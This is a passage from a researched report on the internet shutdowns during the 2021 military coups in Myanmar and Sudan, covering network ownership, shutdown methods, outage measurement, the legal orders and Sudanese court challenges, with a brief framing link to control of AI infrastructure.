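# Network shutdowns during the 2021 military coups in Myanmar and Sudan, and what they imply for control of AI infrastructure

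## What happened in the two coups, and how can a country's internet be switched off?

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and Sudan's on 25 October, and in both countries the internet began to fail before sunrise. These were network shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts to internet or telephone service, national or regional, ordered by whoever holds power. Nepal's king ordered the first nationwide shutdown in 2005, when he declared martial law, and Myanmar's generals ordered the second in 2007. But by 2021 private companies, some of them foreign, ran much of the equipment in both Myanmar and Sudan, so the new rulers needed the companies to obey or a way into their buildings. AI systems also run on machines that companies own and governments can reach, so the two coups are relevant to the control of AI infrastructure.

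### The two seizures of power

Myanmar's army, known as the Tatmadaw, governed the country from 1962 to 2011 and afterwards kept the right to appoint a quarter of parliament. In the general election of November 2020, the National League for Democracy, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won 396 of 476 seats, and the army's proxy party won 33. The army called the vote fraudulent. On 1 February 2021, a day before the new members were due to be sworn in, soldiers detained Aung San Suu Kyi and President Win Myint and confined around 400 members of parliament to a housing complex. Vice-President Myint Swe, whom the army installed as acting president, declared a one-year state of emergency and handed legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

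In Sudan, the army overthrew a government it was already part of. Protests that began over the price of bread in December 2018 ended with the military removing the long-time ruler Omar al-Bashir on 11 April 2019, according to the Institute of Development Studies (2022), a British research centre. A military council took over and at first refused to hand power to civilians. In August 2019 it signed a charter with the opposition coalition for a 39-month transition under a Sovereign Council of officers and civilians. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan headed the council, and a civilian, Abdalla Hamdok, became prime minister. On 25 October 2021, a couple of months before a civilian was due to take over as head of the council, Burhan's forces detained Hamdok and other leading politicians. The military declared a state of emergency and dissolved the transitional government. Burhan said he acted because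 infighting between the military and civilian parties had endangered the country's stability.

The difference affected control of the networks. In Myanmar, the elected government ran the communications ministry until the morning of the coup. In Sudan, the military council appointed a major general in July 2019 to head the Telecommunications and Post Regulatory Authority (TPRA), which licenses and instructs operators. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) reports this appointment and says that the Sovereign Council took direct control of the TPRA two months later. Burhan therefore already had a way to instruct the operators before the coup.

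### Who owned the networks

When Myanmar's generals cut off the internet in 2007, the country had two internet providers, Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT) and BaganNet, and the state controlled both. Less than 1% of the population was online. Under military rule, a SIM card cost about $1,500.

The market opened in 2013. Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar won licences and began service in 2014, and Ooredoo sold SIM cards for about $1.50. A fourth mobile operator, Mytel, received its licence in 2017. Its owners were an army-backed company, a group of local firms, and Viettel, which belongs to Vietnam's defence ministry. So on the eve of the coup, the state owned one of the four mobile operators, the army had a share in another, and foreign companies ran the other two. There were also other internet providers, such as Frontiir. This report has no figure for mobile data use on that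 day, but in 2020 Myanmar's communications ministry deactivated more than 34 million unregistered SIM cards, which suggests how widely phones had spread, even though some people had several cards. *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar* (Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues, 2021) found that the army could censor "surprisingly effectively", although it notes that having so many providers might be expected to hinder a nationwide cut.

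Sudan's market was smaller and more concentrated. *Sudan's Bad Laws, Internet Censorship and Repressed Civil Liberties* (2021) cites the regulator's count of 34.2 million mobile subscriptions in December 2020. Zain had 47% of them, MTN 28% and Sudani, Sudatel's mobile brand, 25%. Zain and MTN were mainly foreign-owned. The government held more than a fifth of Sudatel, and a member of the Sovereign Council chaired its board. The fourth licensed company, Canar, sold fixed lines. Paradigm Initiative's *Sudan Londa 2022* (2023) still lists Canar as foreign-owned, but Freedom House reports that its Emirati shareholder, Etisalat, sold its stake to the Bank of Khartoum in 2016. Freedom House's account is probably right, since it is more specific.

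About 13.7 million Sudanese, 31% of the population, used the internet in January 2021, almost all of them by phone. Fewer than 1% of the population had a fixed broadband subscription in 2018. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its *Sudan woke up without Internet*, written on the day of the coup, puts the mobile share of the country's internet traffic at 83%. Anyone who could stop mobile data at three companies could therefore take nearly all of these users offline.

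### Shutdowns before 2021

Myanmar's 2007 shutdown followed weeks of protest over fuel prices, eventually led by Buddhist monks, and a crackdown that killed up to 200 people. Citizens had been sending photographs and video of the violence abroad. OpenNet Initiative's *Pulling the Plug* reconstructed the shutdown in unusual detail from routing records. Traffic fell to 14% of the previous week's average on 28 September, to 7% the next day and to nothing on 30 September. The near-total cut lasted until 4 October. For about a week after that, the main provider opened the connection mostly between 10 pm and 4 am, the reverse of the nightly cuts of 2021. Few people had a connection at home, so fewer were online at night, and sources told the researchers that the authorities chose those hours for surveillance because they could more easily identify the users they wanted.

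An elected government ordered the next long shutdown. On 20 June 2019 the communications ministry told mobile operators to stop internet traffic in nine townships of Rakhine and Chin States, where the army was fighting the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group. *Unplugged in Myanmar* (2021), by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, traces how the order changed. The ministry lifted it in five townships in September 2019, imposed it there again in February 2020, and lifted it in one township, Maungdaw, that May. In August 2020 it allowed second-generation (2G) mobile service in all nine townships, but at speeds so low that users reportedly could not load a web page. The ministry issued the order under Section 77 of the Telecommunications Law, which it also used in March 2020 to have 2,147 websites blocked. The army therefore inherited the law, a ministry used to invoking it, and operators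 used to receiving such orders. Two days after the coup, the ministry restored service in Rakhine and Chin and ordered every provider in the country to block Facebook, again under Section 77.

Sudan had even more practice at shutdowns, which Madory (2021), in *Internet blackout in Sudan now in fifth day following military coup*, traces back to September 2013. During the protests against Bashir, the authorities blocked social media and messaging apps for 68 days, from 21 December 2018 to 26 February 2019 (dates from Tomé, 2021, *Sudan*). Many people got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry traffic through a server elsewhere, and those who could not install one paid a phone shop to do it. In early June 2019, security forces attacked a protest in Khartoum and killed 127 people. The military council that had replaced Bashir went further than the earlier block and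 cut mobile internet across the country for 36 days, from 3 June to 9 July. Some Canar and Sudatel fixed lines, the kind that government offices tended to use, still worked intermittently. A Khartoum court ordered Zain to restore service that July, and a Zain executive disclosed that the company had acted on orders from the TPRA.

After that, the cuts became almost routine. In May 2020 the authorities stopped mobile data in Kassala for three days, while fixed lines stayed up. In September 2020 and June 2021, they turned off the internet for several hours a day during school examinations to prevent cheating. Global Voices reports that operators warned subscribers of the exam cuts by text message, saying that the judicial authorities had ordered them but not naming a law. By October 2021, Sudan's operators had cut off their customers many times at the request of several branches of the state.

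### Where service can be cut

A message from a phone in Khartoum or Yangon to a server abroad passes through a radio mast, the mobile operator's central equipment and routers, and an international cable. Someone can interrupt it at any of these points, and the point they choose determines who has to cooperate and which communications still work.

**Power and equipment.** The crudest way to shut down a network is to turn off the electricity, pull out cables or destroy the machines in a data centre or at a mast. Anyone who can get into the building or who controls the power supply can do this without the operator's engineers. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a guide for the digital-rights group Access Now, describes power cuts in Syrian districts where protests were about to start, masts turned off near polling stations in Malaysian Borneo in 2013, and fibre cables cut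 with an axe during Malawi's vote count in 2019. Björksten adds that a state may not trust a multinational with headquarters abroad to carry out its order, and may prefer to act through a local power company, a reason that fits both coups. Calls and data both stop for everyone who depends on the disabled equipment, but satellite links and networks that use other sites keep working.

**The access point name.** To use mobile data, a phone sends the network a request containing an access point name (APN), which identifies the gateway between the mobile network and the internet. The operator's central equipment checks the request, opens a data session and assigns the phone an address. If the operator's engineers disable the APN, no session opens, and the phone shows a signal but loads nothing. Ordinary calls, text messages and fixed broadband can continue because they don't depend on that session.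 Disabling the APN requires access to the operator's controls, so the authorities must either get the operator to obey a directive or put somebody at those controls. Björksten explains that where most people connect by phone, a government can stop them posting pictures of unrest by cutting mobile data alone. A milder version leaves data on but forces phones down to 2G, as in Rakhine in 2020. The Internet Society's *From Content Blocking to National Shutdowns* points out that outsiders have trouble telling such slowing from ordinary congestion.

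**Routes.** The internet is a collection of separate networks, each of which uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to. When an operator withdraws its announcements, other networks no longer have a path to its customers and drop traffic meant for them. The operator's engineers can cut these routes in minutes, and so can the company that connects the operator to the wider internet. Mobile masts, phone calls and traffic between the operator's own customers can keep working. A provider can also block a service by announcing that service's addresses itself and discarding the traffic it receives. On 5 February 2021, a small Myanmar company apparently meant to block Twitter this way within the country, but it let the false route leak abroad.

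**The international gateway.** Whoever runs the routers at the border can cut off every provider behind them at once. This is the closest thing to a kill switch for a whole country, but it works only to the extent that the state controls the international connections. Myanmar's government had strong control of them in 2007. Eubanks (2007), in *Myanmar Internet turned off*, a post to a network engineers' mailing list, knew of only one landing station for fibre cable in the country. During the cut, people inside Myanmar could still reach websites ending in .mm, and government offices still exchanged data over the domestic network. But on 1 October BaganNet's routers connected through a company in Singapore, and its users were online for six hours while MPT was still offline. In 2021 Sudan had five submarine cables and three companies with their own gateways, Sudatel, Zain and Canar, so cutting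 the country off at the border meant ordering each company to do it.

**Blocking by name or address.** The most selective shutdowns leave the connection up and block particular sites. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address (the IP address), and a provider can have its DNS servers return a false answer or none. Users may get around this by switching to a different DNS server. Blocking the IP address itself is harder to evade without a VPN, but many sites share addresses. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a block on one address in March 2021 may have made more than 10,000 websites unreachable. Each provider has to apply the blocklist on its own equipment, and everything not on the list keeps working, including banks and government offices. A whitelist instead blocks everything except approved services.

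### How outsiders detect a shutdown

Governments seldom publish their shutdown directives, so much of the evidence about both coups comes from network measurement. The main public system is Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), an academic project. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the three signals it monitors. The first is routing data from the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Monitoring stations around the world record which routes they can see, and every five minutes IODA counts the visible blocks of 256 addresses for each country and operator. The second is active probing, in which IODA sends small test packets to about 4.2 million such blocks at least once every ten minutes and counts the blocks that respond. The third is junk traffic from misconfigured and infected computers, collected at a stretch of almost unused address space. When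 a country's computers go offline, its share of this traffic shrinks. IODA raises an alarm when the BGP count falls below 99% of the previous day's median, but junk traffic is less steady, so it has to fall below 25% of the week's median.

All three can miss a mobile cut. Operators commonly put many phones behind a few shared public addresses (carrier-grade network address translation), so a test packet from outside cannot reach an individual phone. Any response comes from the operator's own equipment, which stays on when an engineer disables the APN. The routes stay up too. When Myanmar's operators stopped mobile data on 15 March 2021, Padmanabhan and colleagues found no sign of it in IODA's data, but it was plain in traffic records from Kentik, a network-monitoring company whose customers include large carriers and content providers and which logs how much data flows to and from each operator.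 A night-time cut stands out less in traffic records because people use the internet less at night. The shutdown during Sudan's coup was still clear in these records, and Madory, who works at Kentik, could time the loss of traffic to Zain and Sudatel at about 4:25 in the morning and to MTN at about 6:10.

Website blocking has to be measured from inside the country, because the country's internet connection looks normal from abroad. Volunteers run an app from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) that looks up a site's address, tries to connect and requests the page, then compares each step with the same attempt from an uncensored server. The step where the results differ shows whether the provider tampered with the address lookup or blocked the address.

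None of these instruments records who gave the order, and cables also break by accident. Bischof and colleagues compared 219 national shutdowns with 714 spontaneous outages and found that shutdowns tend to begin on the hour and recur at regular intervals. Shutdowns were also many times more likely on days of elections, protests and coups, while spontaneous outages were no more frequent on those days. These patterns are good evidence of intent in general, but for a single event they must be combined with leaked orders, company statements or court papers. The record for Sudan is also thinner than the one for Myanmar. IODA's list of outages is incomplete from August 2021, and the whole system went offline during a move between institutions that November, when Sudan's shutdown ended. The measurements of that shutdown come mostly from companies such as Kentik and Cloudflare, whose traffic logs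 other researchers cannot freely inspect.

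## How did Myanmar's army take control of the networks?

Myanmar's army cut the internet by force on the morning of the coup. Within three days it was instead sending orders to operators through a ministry. By mid-February, most providers were going offline from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. every day.

### Soldiers in the data centres

The fullest account of the first hours is Deccan Herald's *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*, a reprint of a New York Times report from February 2021. Before dawn on 1 February, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered data centres in Yangon and other cities and forced technicians at gunpoint to turn off the internet. They also cut wires without knowing what the wires were for. The account relies on two unnamed people, an eyewitness and someone with second-hand knowledge. It omits the companies' names and the hour of each raid, which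 limits what anyone can conclude from the network measurements.

Telenor's records fit this account. Its *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022* lists twelve events up to 14 February and labels ten of them directives. The entry for 1 February describes a "forced" nationwide shutdown. Telenor doesn't mention soldiers there, but "forced" suggests that the company had no written order to assess that morning.

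The army probably needed soldiers to take control of the networks because, at three in the morning, the elected government still controlled the Ministry of Transport and Communications, which issued legal orders to operators.

Padmanabhan and colleagues reconstructed what happened to Myanmar's networks by combining IODA's three signals with Kentik's traffic records from 30 January to 5 May, OONI's website tests from February to April, and two public archives of routing data. At 3:30 am local time on 1 February, the networks began to disappear from the internet's routing tables. The number of reachable blocks of 256 addresses fell 46%, from 695 to 376. Kentik's total for national traffic barely changed, but the traffic it recorded for individual providers fell at the same times as IODA's signals.

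The four mobile operators went down at different hours. ARTICLE 19 worked from the same IODA data and adds when each came back.

| Operator | Main owners | Outage began | Extent | Service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor | Norwegian company | about 3:30 am | partial | gradually, from about 2 pm |
| Ooredoo | Qatari company | about 3:30 am | nearly total | gradually, from about 2 pm |
| MPT | Myanmar state | soon after 6:30 am | nearly total | quickly, at about 10 am |
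| Mytel | army-backed company, Viettel, local firms | soon after 6:30 am | nearly total | quickly, at about 10 am |

The foreign-owned operators were therefore down for about ten hours, while the two closest to the state and the army were down for less than four. Two other providers, Frontiir and Yatanarpon Teleport (YTP), had no significant outage. OONI's *Myanmar* (2021), an earlier report by several of the same researchers, adds that Telenor's and Ooredoo's connectivity dropped at 3:30 and dropped further after 6:30, when MPT and Mytel went down. Freedom House reports that all mobile data was lost at 8 am, a loss that IODA could easily have missed.

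### Orders under section 77

By 3 February the army controlled the ministry, which began issuing orders under section 77 of the 2013 Telecommunications Law. The section applies "when an emergency situation arises to operate for public interest". It allows the ministry to direct a licence holder to suspend a service, stop carrying a particular form of communication, intercept messages or obtain information. The ministry may also take temporary control of the service and its equipment. On a broad reading, that last power would have covered much of what the soldiers did on 1 February if the ministry had ordered it. Operators already knew about the interception power. Inquirer's *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021), a Reuters report, describes orders in the months before the coup to install spyware for the army's use.

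The section has few limits. Telenor's *Authority Request Legal Overview* (2017) concluded that the ministry had wide discretion to order interception. The ministry needed the government's approval, but the law contained no test of what was in the public interest. ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar telecommunications law* adds that the law does not define "emergency situation" either, and that no judge reviews the emergency powers before the ministry uses them. The law provided for an independent commission with a procedure for settling disputes with operators, but by 2021 no government had set it up. The main outside check on the ministry was therefore the government's approval, which the army controlled after the coup.

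Published accounts attribute the orders to the communications ministry but don't name the official who signed them. Freedom House reports that the ministry was apparently acting on instructions from the Ministry of Home Affairs, which the army controlled. Two people told the New York Times that the army also put officers from its Signal Corps in charge of the Posts and Telecommunications Department, the part of the communications ministry that regulates operators. So army officers probably decided what was in the orders, even though a civilian ministry issued them.

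Telenor was the only operator that published the orders, and it stopped on 14 February after learning that further disclosure could endanger its staff. Freedom House found that the authorities came to give many orders by telephone, and that companies kept the exact terms secret, partly for fear of the Official Secrets Act. When the authorities had wireless broadband cut on 1 April, at least one company received the order in an email that gave no reason or legal basis. Nobody is known to have challenged any of the orders in court, but at least one company reportedly resisted an order from the ministry with some success.

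The army also wanted a stronger law. The week after the coup, the authorities sent operators a draft Cyber Security Law and told the foreign companies that they could not reject it. Section 50 would have let ministries act in the "public interest" without an emergency and directly control online services' equipment. The army had not adopted the draft by July 2021, although it moved some other provisions into an existing law in February. ARTICLE 19 suggests that the army left the legal basis for shutdowns alone because the old law was already broad enough. In the first two weeks, section 77 was sufficient for every order whose legal basis became public, which supports this explanation.

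### From a single day to every night

On 6 February, as protests grew, the ministry directed all mobile operators to shut down their data networks. Calls and text messages kept working. Connectivity fell over several hours, to 54% of normal at 10 am and 16% at 2 pm, according to readings from the monitoring group NetBlocks cited in ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar*, a statement from the same day. Padmanabhan and colleagues put the outage at 28 hours, and OONI and Freedom House at about 30. The order Telenor disclosed covered mobile data, yet the outage affected most internet providers. Either the fixed-line companies received unpublished orders of their own, or they lost the connections they bought from others.

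IODA still detected some connectivity in Myanmar during those hours, probably from the operators' routers, but Kentik recorded almost no traffic. Google's public figures for its own services show the same drop. Providers went down at slightly different times on 6 February, but most came back at almost the same time the next day.

The nightly cuts started at 1 am on 15 February and continued for 72 nights, until 28 April. They usually lasted eight hours, and most providers disconnected and reconnected at the same times. Padmanabhan and colleagues compare them to a physical curfew and to night-time cuts in Libya in 2011 and Gabon in 2016. The timing let businesses work during the day but made it harder for opponents to organise at night. The authorities also used the nights for technical work, since more websites and VPNs were blocked each morning.

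In mid-March the authorities began to close off one type of connection after another. On the morning of 15 March, mobile data stayed off when the rest of the internet came back. Kentik recorded sharp drops in traffic on MPT, Mytel, Telenor and Ooredoo even in the daytime, while a large provider without a mobile network lost traffic only at night. The authorities cut public Wi-Fi next, on 17 March according to ARTICLE 19 and on 18 March according to Freedom House. On 30 March the city authority in Bago ordered providers to report the home addresses of their wireless customers. On 1 April the authorities ordered a halt to wireless broadband, the radio-based service that most connected households used.

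That left fixed lines, which worked only between 9 am and 1 am until 28 April. ARTICLE 19 cites an estimate of 600,000 fibre connections in a country of 54 million and concludes that less than 1% of the population still had internet access. This is too low, because the number of connections equals slightly more than 1% of the population and members of a household share one. Freedom House estimates that between 0.5% and 5% of internet users had a fixed line, and the upper end seems more plausible. Either way, the great majority of users had lost their usual connection. People who ordered a new line waited from a week to more than a month, partly because engineers were afraid that security forces would shoot them on the way to a job.

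### Was there a kill switch?

Padmanabhan and colleagues infer from the uneven start on 1 February that Myanmar had no nationwide kill switch. Providers appear to have received their orders, or acted on them, at different times, and some complied more thoroughly than others. The researchers interpret the providers' later synchrony as a sign that the army had tightened its hold on them. They also suggest that, in a country with many providers, the extent of government control over the internet could be one indicator of political control, which is hard to observe from outside under authoritarian rule.

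The conclusion that the army had no single kill switch is convincing, because an army with one would have had little reason to send soldiers with wire cutters to buildings in several cities. Myanmar also had seven international gateways, three undersea and four overland, and private companies had begun to share in their ownership. There is no sign that the army acquired such a switch in the following months. The ministry kept sending orders to the providers, which carried them out on their own equipment.

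The uneven timing is weaker evidence that the army coordinated badly. Soldiers who go from one building to another will cause staggered outages even when everyone follows a good plan. Raids at different hours could explain the three-hour gap between Telenor and MPT, but nobody can match the raids to the drops in the data without knowing when and where each one happened. The army may also have kept MPT and Mytel running on purpose, for its own communications while soldiers detained politicians, and the early return of both networks fits that explanation. MPT manages much of the country's telecommunications infrastructure, so if Telenor and Ooredoo sent some of their traffic over MPT's lines, the MPT outage would explain why both fell further after 6:30. These explanations are conjecture, but they fit the routing data as well as confusion among the plotters does. ARTICLE 19, which also concludes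 that the army had no kill switch, lists other possible causes: unclear orders, too few people to supervise them, and operators that each carried out the shutdown in their own way.

The depth of an outage also doesn't measure how fully an operator obeyed. On 15 February, IODA's readings for Telenor fell only to about half their normal level, while those for MPT fell to almost nothing. Telenor had probably still disconnected its customers but left its routers on, since Kentik found negligible user traffic in the country during the nightly cuts.

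The synchronized cuts from mid-February show that all the main providers received the same order and obeyed it. These cuts were also easier to carry out than those of 1 February, when technicians faced soldiers before dawn without notice. Providers now knew they had to disconnect at 1 am and could program the cut in advance, and OONI suspected that they had automated it. Some of the improvement in coordination was therefore due to warning and practice. The Signal Corps appointments and the end of Telenor's disclosures the day before the nightly cuts began are better evidence that the army had consolidated its hold on the sector.

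Myanmar gives less support to the broader suggestion that control of the internet indicates political control. By late February the providers were switching off in unison, but in the same weeks street protests were gaining strength and the army was threatening the communications ministry's own employees for joining strikes against the coup. Anyone who judged the army's political control by the precision of the nightly cuts would have overestimated it.

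### Blocking Facebook, Twitter and Instagram

For many people in Myanmar the internet meant Facebook. International Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) gives an estimate of more than 27 million users in January 2021, about half the population. On 3 February the ministry ordered providers to block Facebook until midnight on the 7th. OONI's volunteers detected the block on several networks the next day, and MPT cut off WhatsApp and Instagram as well. A further order on 5 February covered Twitter and Instagram and had no end date. Facebook remained blocked after the 7th.

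Orders for less prominent targets followed, and Telenor recorded seven more between 9 and 14 February, mostly for lists of IP addresses. *Months After Coup, Myanmar Accelerates Toward Surveillance State* (2021), an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a senior MPT official who said that over several weeks the authorities had told the company to block "hundreds of thousands" of addresses.

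OONI found, as did Padmanabhan and colleagues, that most failed tests in February pointed to IP blocking. In 2020, DNS tampering had been more common. Telenor's list supports the finding for February because it includes repeated orders against IP addresses. This evidence contradicts a New York Times report that the authorities preferred to have operators tamper with DNS.

Providers applied the orders unevenly. Wikipedia was unreachable on several networks from about 20 February but available on others. Frontiir blocked one of Facebook's addresses and left another open, perhaps because its list was incomplete. On a small network called UniLink, some tests of Wikipedia succeeded and others failed on the same day. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that each provider carried out the blocks at its own discretion. Their evidence is strongest for February, when many more volunteers ran tests,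 partly because the hacker group Anonymous had encouraged people in Myanmar to do so.

The effects sometimes reached users outside Myanmar. Campana Mythic, part of the group that installed Myanmar's first private undersea cable, leaked a false route for Twitter on 5 February. It announced a block of 256 addresses belonging to Twitter, and four networks in Singapore and one in Vietnam accepted the announcement and passed it on. Some users outside Myanmar could not reach Twitter because their traffic went to Campana Mythic instead. Kentik measured only a small volume of such traffic, and a private contact confirmed to the researchers that the leak was an accident.

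Blocking addresses shared by several services disrupted unrelated sites inside the country. From 24 to 27 February, four networks blocked a Google address that served Snapchat, a site about pagan festivals, and the website of Outline, a VPN tool. The authorities almost certainly did not mean to block all three. The four networks blocked the same address on the same days, which suggests they were working from a common list, even though other networks ignored it.

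In a similar but less clear case from March, somebody had probably put the pandemic tracker coronavirus.app on a blocklist deliberately. OONI had already found three networks blocking it by name in February, and a block by name doesn't spread to other sites at the same address. Padmanabhan and colleagues think the March block may have been accidental, because the site shared an address with the website of an anti-censorship tool. If the site was listed deliberately, the accidental damage would have fallen on the thousands of other sites at that address.

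### The whitelist

By April the army had tried selective blocking and then a near-total shutdown. According to International Crisis Group, blocking individual sites had little effect because people got round it with free VPNs and similar tools, and the shutdown that followed was very costly for the economy. The army had neither the money nor the staff to build a filtering system like China's, and its unpopularity made it hard to recruit engineers who could build one. A whitelist is easier to run because the censor only has to list what to allow.

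Sources differ on when the list was issued. CSIS describes it alongside the end of the nightly cuts in April, ARTICLE 19 places it in May, and Freedom House dates it to 25 May. CSIS and Freedom House are probably describing the same list, since CSIS's count of more than 750 services and 450 domains adds up to about the 1,200 services that Freedom House reports. The authorities most likely let some banking and business apps work again in late April, as the nightly cuts ended, and issued the full list about a month later. This would also explain why International Crisis Group, writing on 18 May, was already describing the beginnings of a national "intranet" of approved apps.

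Most of the listed services were for commerce or entertainment. CSIS counts more than 300 business applications, including those of Microsoft and Google, over 50 banking and payment firms, more than 60 entertainment and gaming sites, 20 delivery services and 10 educational sites. The list included YouTube, Netflix, Tinder and the Chinese messaging app WeChat, as well as CNN and the New York Times, which had reported the data-centre raids. The ministry also approved WhatsApp and Instagram, which providers had been blocking since February. It left out Facebook and Twitter. People could therefore send encrypted messages on an approved service again, but the list kept them off Facebook, the platform that opponents of the coup relied on most to reach a large public.

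It is unclear to what extent the whitelist ever blocked everything that was not on it. According to ARTICLE 19, the ministry ordered providers to restrict everything that was not on the list. Freedom House describes a milder measure, a set of approved services that providers were allowed to unblock. In July 2021 people could still open many sites that were presumably not on the list, and which sites they could reach depended on their provider, as it had in February. ARTICLE 19 could not establish whether the order was still in force.

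The army could still shut down the internet completely. On 4 June the authorities cut every kind of internet connection for one hour while the National Unity Government, the parallel administration formed by opponents of the coup, held a press conference.

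## How did Sudan's army cut the internet, and how did a court get it restored?

Sudan's army cut mobile data before dawn on 25 October 2021 and kept most of the country offline until 18 November. Unlike Myanmar's generals, it had influence over the regulator from the start, but it seems to have sent soldiers to the operators as well. A consumer group and several lawyers sued the operators, and a Khartoum judge ruled for them repeatedly during the shutdown. The internet came back on the day he ordered the company heads detained. His order probably influenced the timing, but the army had other reasons to restore service that week.

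### Two ways of cutting mobile data

Traffic to Zain and Sudatel stopped at about 4:25 a.m. and traffic to MTN at about 6:10 a.m. Global Voices, citing NetBlocks, reports that the operators had disabled the APN, as they did in June 2019. Zain and MTN sold internet access only over their mobile networks, so all their customers went offline. *The Socio-Economic Impact of the Internet Shutdown in Sudan* (Hamad, 2022) suggests that in 2019 the authorities may have spared fixed lines on purpose, so that companies with fixed-line licences could keep operating while most people had no connection.

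Mobile service returned briefly on the second day. According to NetBlocks (2021), it came back at 4 pm on 26 October, in the 35th hour of the shutdown, and some messages and videos got out. Madory found from Kentik's traffic records that service lasted little more than an hour, while Global Voices reports two hours and Internet Society four. The figures may differ partly because operators reconnected and disconnected at different times. Global Voices also says service returned after almost 12 hours, which would be the afternoon of the coup and is almost certainly a mistake.

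When service stopped again, the operators used a different method, according to Global Voices. They blocked all traffic from outside Sudan and carried only services hosted inside the country, such as online banking and taxi apps. Under such a block, a phone can open a data session and obtain an address, but it receives nothing it requests from abroad. Internet Society also mentions reports of working bank apps and suggests that their traffic went through Sudan's internet exchange point, where the country's networks pass traffic directly to one another. The result resembled Myanmar's whitelist, but nobody had to draw up a list because a service worked if its servers were in Sudan.

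Neither account of the second method includes measurements. Outside observers could hardly have told it apart from a disabled APN, because both cut traffic between Sudan and the rest of the world to almost nothing. The exemption for local services was incomplete. Radio Dabanga, a Sudanese station based in the Netherlands, cites an Al Jazeera report in *Sudan’s Telecommunications Authority will not restore internet service* that the loss of electronic payments had hurt customs, ports and banks. Perhaps the payment systems depended on servers abroad.

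The change of method may explain why service briefly returned. If engineers re-enabled the APN before they had finished blocking foreign traffic, customers would have had normal access until the block was complete. Alternatively, the army may have started to restore service and then changed its mind. On the same day, Burhan accused online media of "instigating sedition" and promised that internet services would "gradually return", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan court orders end to internet shutdown*.

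It is also unclear how far the shutdown affected fixed lines. Global Voices reports that only mobile data went off. Internet Society reports that the army cut both fixed and mobile connections, as does the statement from the day of the coup in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Authorities in Sudan must stop imposing telecommunication blackouts to control information flow*. NetBlocks describes a loss of mobile service and "some" fixed-line service. Cloudflare saw traffic from desktop computers fall as well, but this doesn't show that fixed lines were cut, since a computer can connect through a phone.

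NetBlocks's account is probably closest to the truth. On the first day it measured national connectivity at 34% of the ordinary level, and the statement from that day cites a significant dip in data from IODA and Google. In 2019, when the authorities disabled only mobile data, Hamad found no big drop in IODA's signals for Sudan as a whole, so the 2021 shutdown seems to have reached beyond the mobile networks. Some fixed-line networks must have survived the first day, however, because many of those remaining went down for several hours three weeks later, on 17 November, during the deadliest protests up to that point. *Sudan was cut off from the Internet for 25 days* (Tomé and Azevedo, 2021) shows the country's traffic falling close to zero at about 1 pm that day. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, reports that all telecom services stopped, not only the internet.

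### Soldiers, a written order and the law

The operators told the court that the shutdown began when armed soldiers entered their control rooms and ordered them to cut the internet. Radio Dabanga's *Khartoum court rules end to Sudan’s internet blackout* quotes Yasir Mirghani, the head of the Sudanese Consumer Protection Society, describing this defence. Mirghani was suing the companies and had no reason to invent a defence for them, so they very likely did plead it. The defence itself is less certain to be true, because the companies faced a claim for damages and had good reason to stress that they had acted under force. No account names the buildings or the hour, but the defence fits the order in which the networks failed, with MTN going down an hour and three-quarters after Zain and Sudatel.

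If the soldiers did come, it is not obvious why the army needed them, since Burhan's council already controlled the TPRA and operators were used to obeying it. The army may have feared that an order sent in advance could warn the politicians it was about to arrest, or it may have doubted that engineers would answer a phone call at four in the morning, but both explanations are guesses.

There was also a written order, dated 25 October and leaked on 11 November, that imposed a temporary nationwide shutdown to protect Sudan's unity and security. Radio Dabanga attributes it to the Transitional Military Council, the body that ruled Sudan in 2019, while Global Voices and the regulator attribute it to Burhan as commander-in-chief.

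Global Voices names two laws as the basis for the shutdown. Article 6(d) of the Armed Forces Act requires the army to respond to legally defined emergencies, and Article 8(2) of the 1997 emergency law allows the president to legislate without parliament. As Global Voices describes them, neither provision mentions communications, and the second gives powers to the president. Burhan was not president, and he had just dissolved the council that served as Sudan's collective head of state. Global Voices also argues that every decision of a government that seized power in a coup was unconstitutional, including its use of these laws.

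The 2019 transitional charter also guaranteed a right to use the internet, but only "without prejudice to public order, safety, and morals", as Global Voices noted. A government could easily argue that a state of emergency fell under that exception. A judge hearing a case based on the charter would therefore have had to decide, two weeks after a coup, what public order required.

### A claim about subscription contracts

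Days after the coup, the Consumer Protection Society, Mirghani, the lawyer Abdelazim Hassan and other subscribers brought a narrow case against the operators, based on their subscription contracts. The judge, Tarig Abdellatif, could consider whether the companies owed their customers the service they had sold them. He did not have to decide whether the coup was lawful or give the army an order.

Hassan had tested this approach in 2019. CIPESA, an African organisation that works on internet policy, reports that he sued Zain as an individual customer that June. On 23 June the court ordered Zain to restore his connection, which it did, but only for his SIM card. Hassan then brought a class action, and on 9 July the court ordered Zain, MTN and Sudani to restore service to all their customers. They complied promptly. During the litigation, Zain could not produce a written shutdown order and said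 that "high authorities" had given the order orally. In September 2019 the court told MTN and Sudani to publish apologies on the front pages of Khartoum's newspapers.

The first ruling of 2021 came on 9 November, the sixteenth day of the shutdown. Reuters' *Court orders restoration of Sudan internet access* (2021) reports that it applied to the country's three main providers. The headline of Sudans Post's *Sudanese court orders military to restore internet* (2021) is misleading, because the order quoted in the article was addressed to the companies. Abdellatif told them to restore service "to their subscribers" immediately and said they could cut it only on terms agreed in the contract. The companies reconnected only Mirghani's number and seven others.

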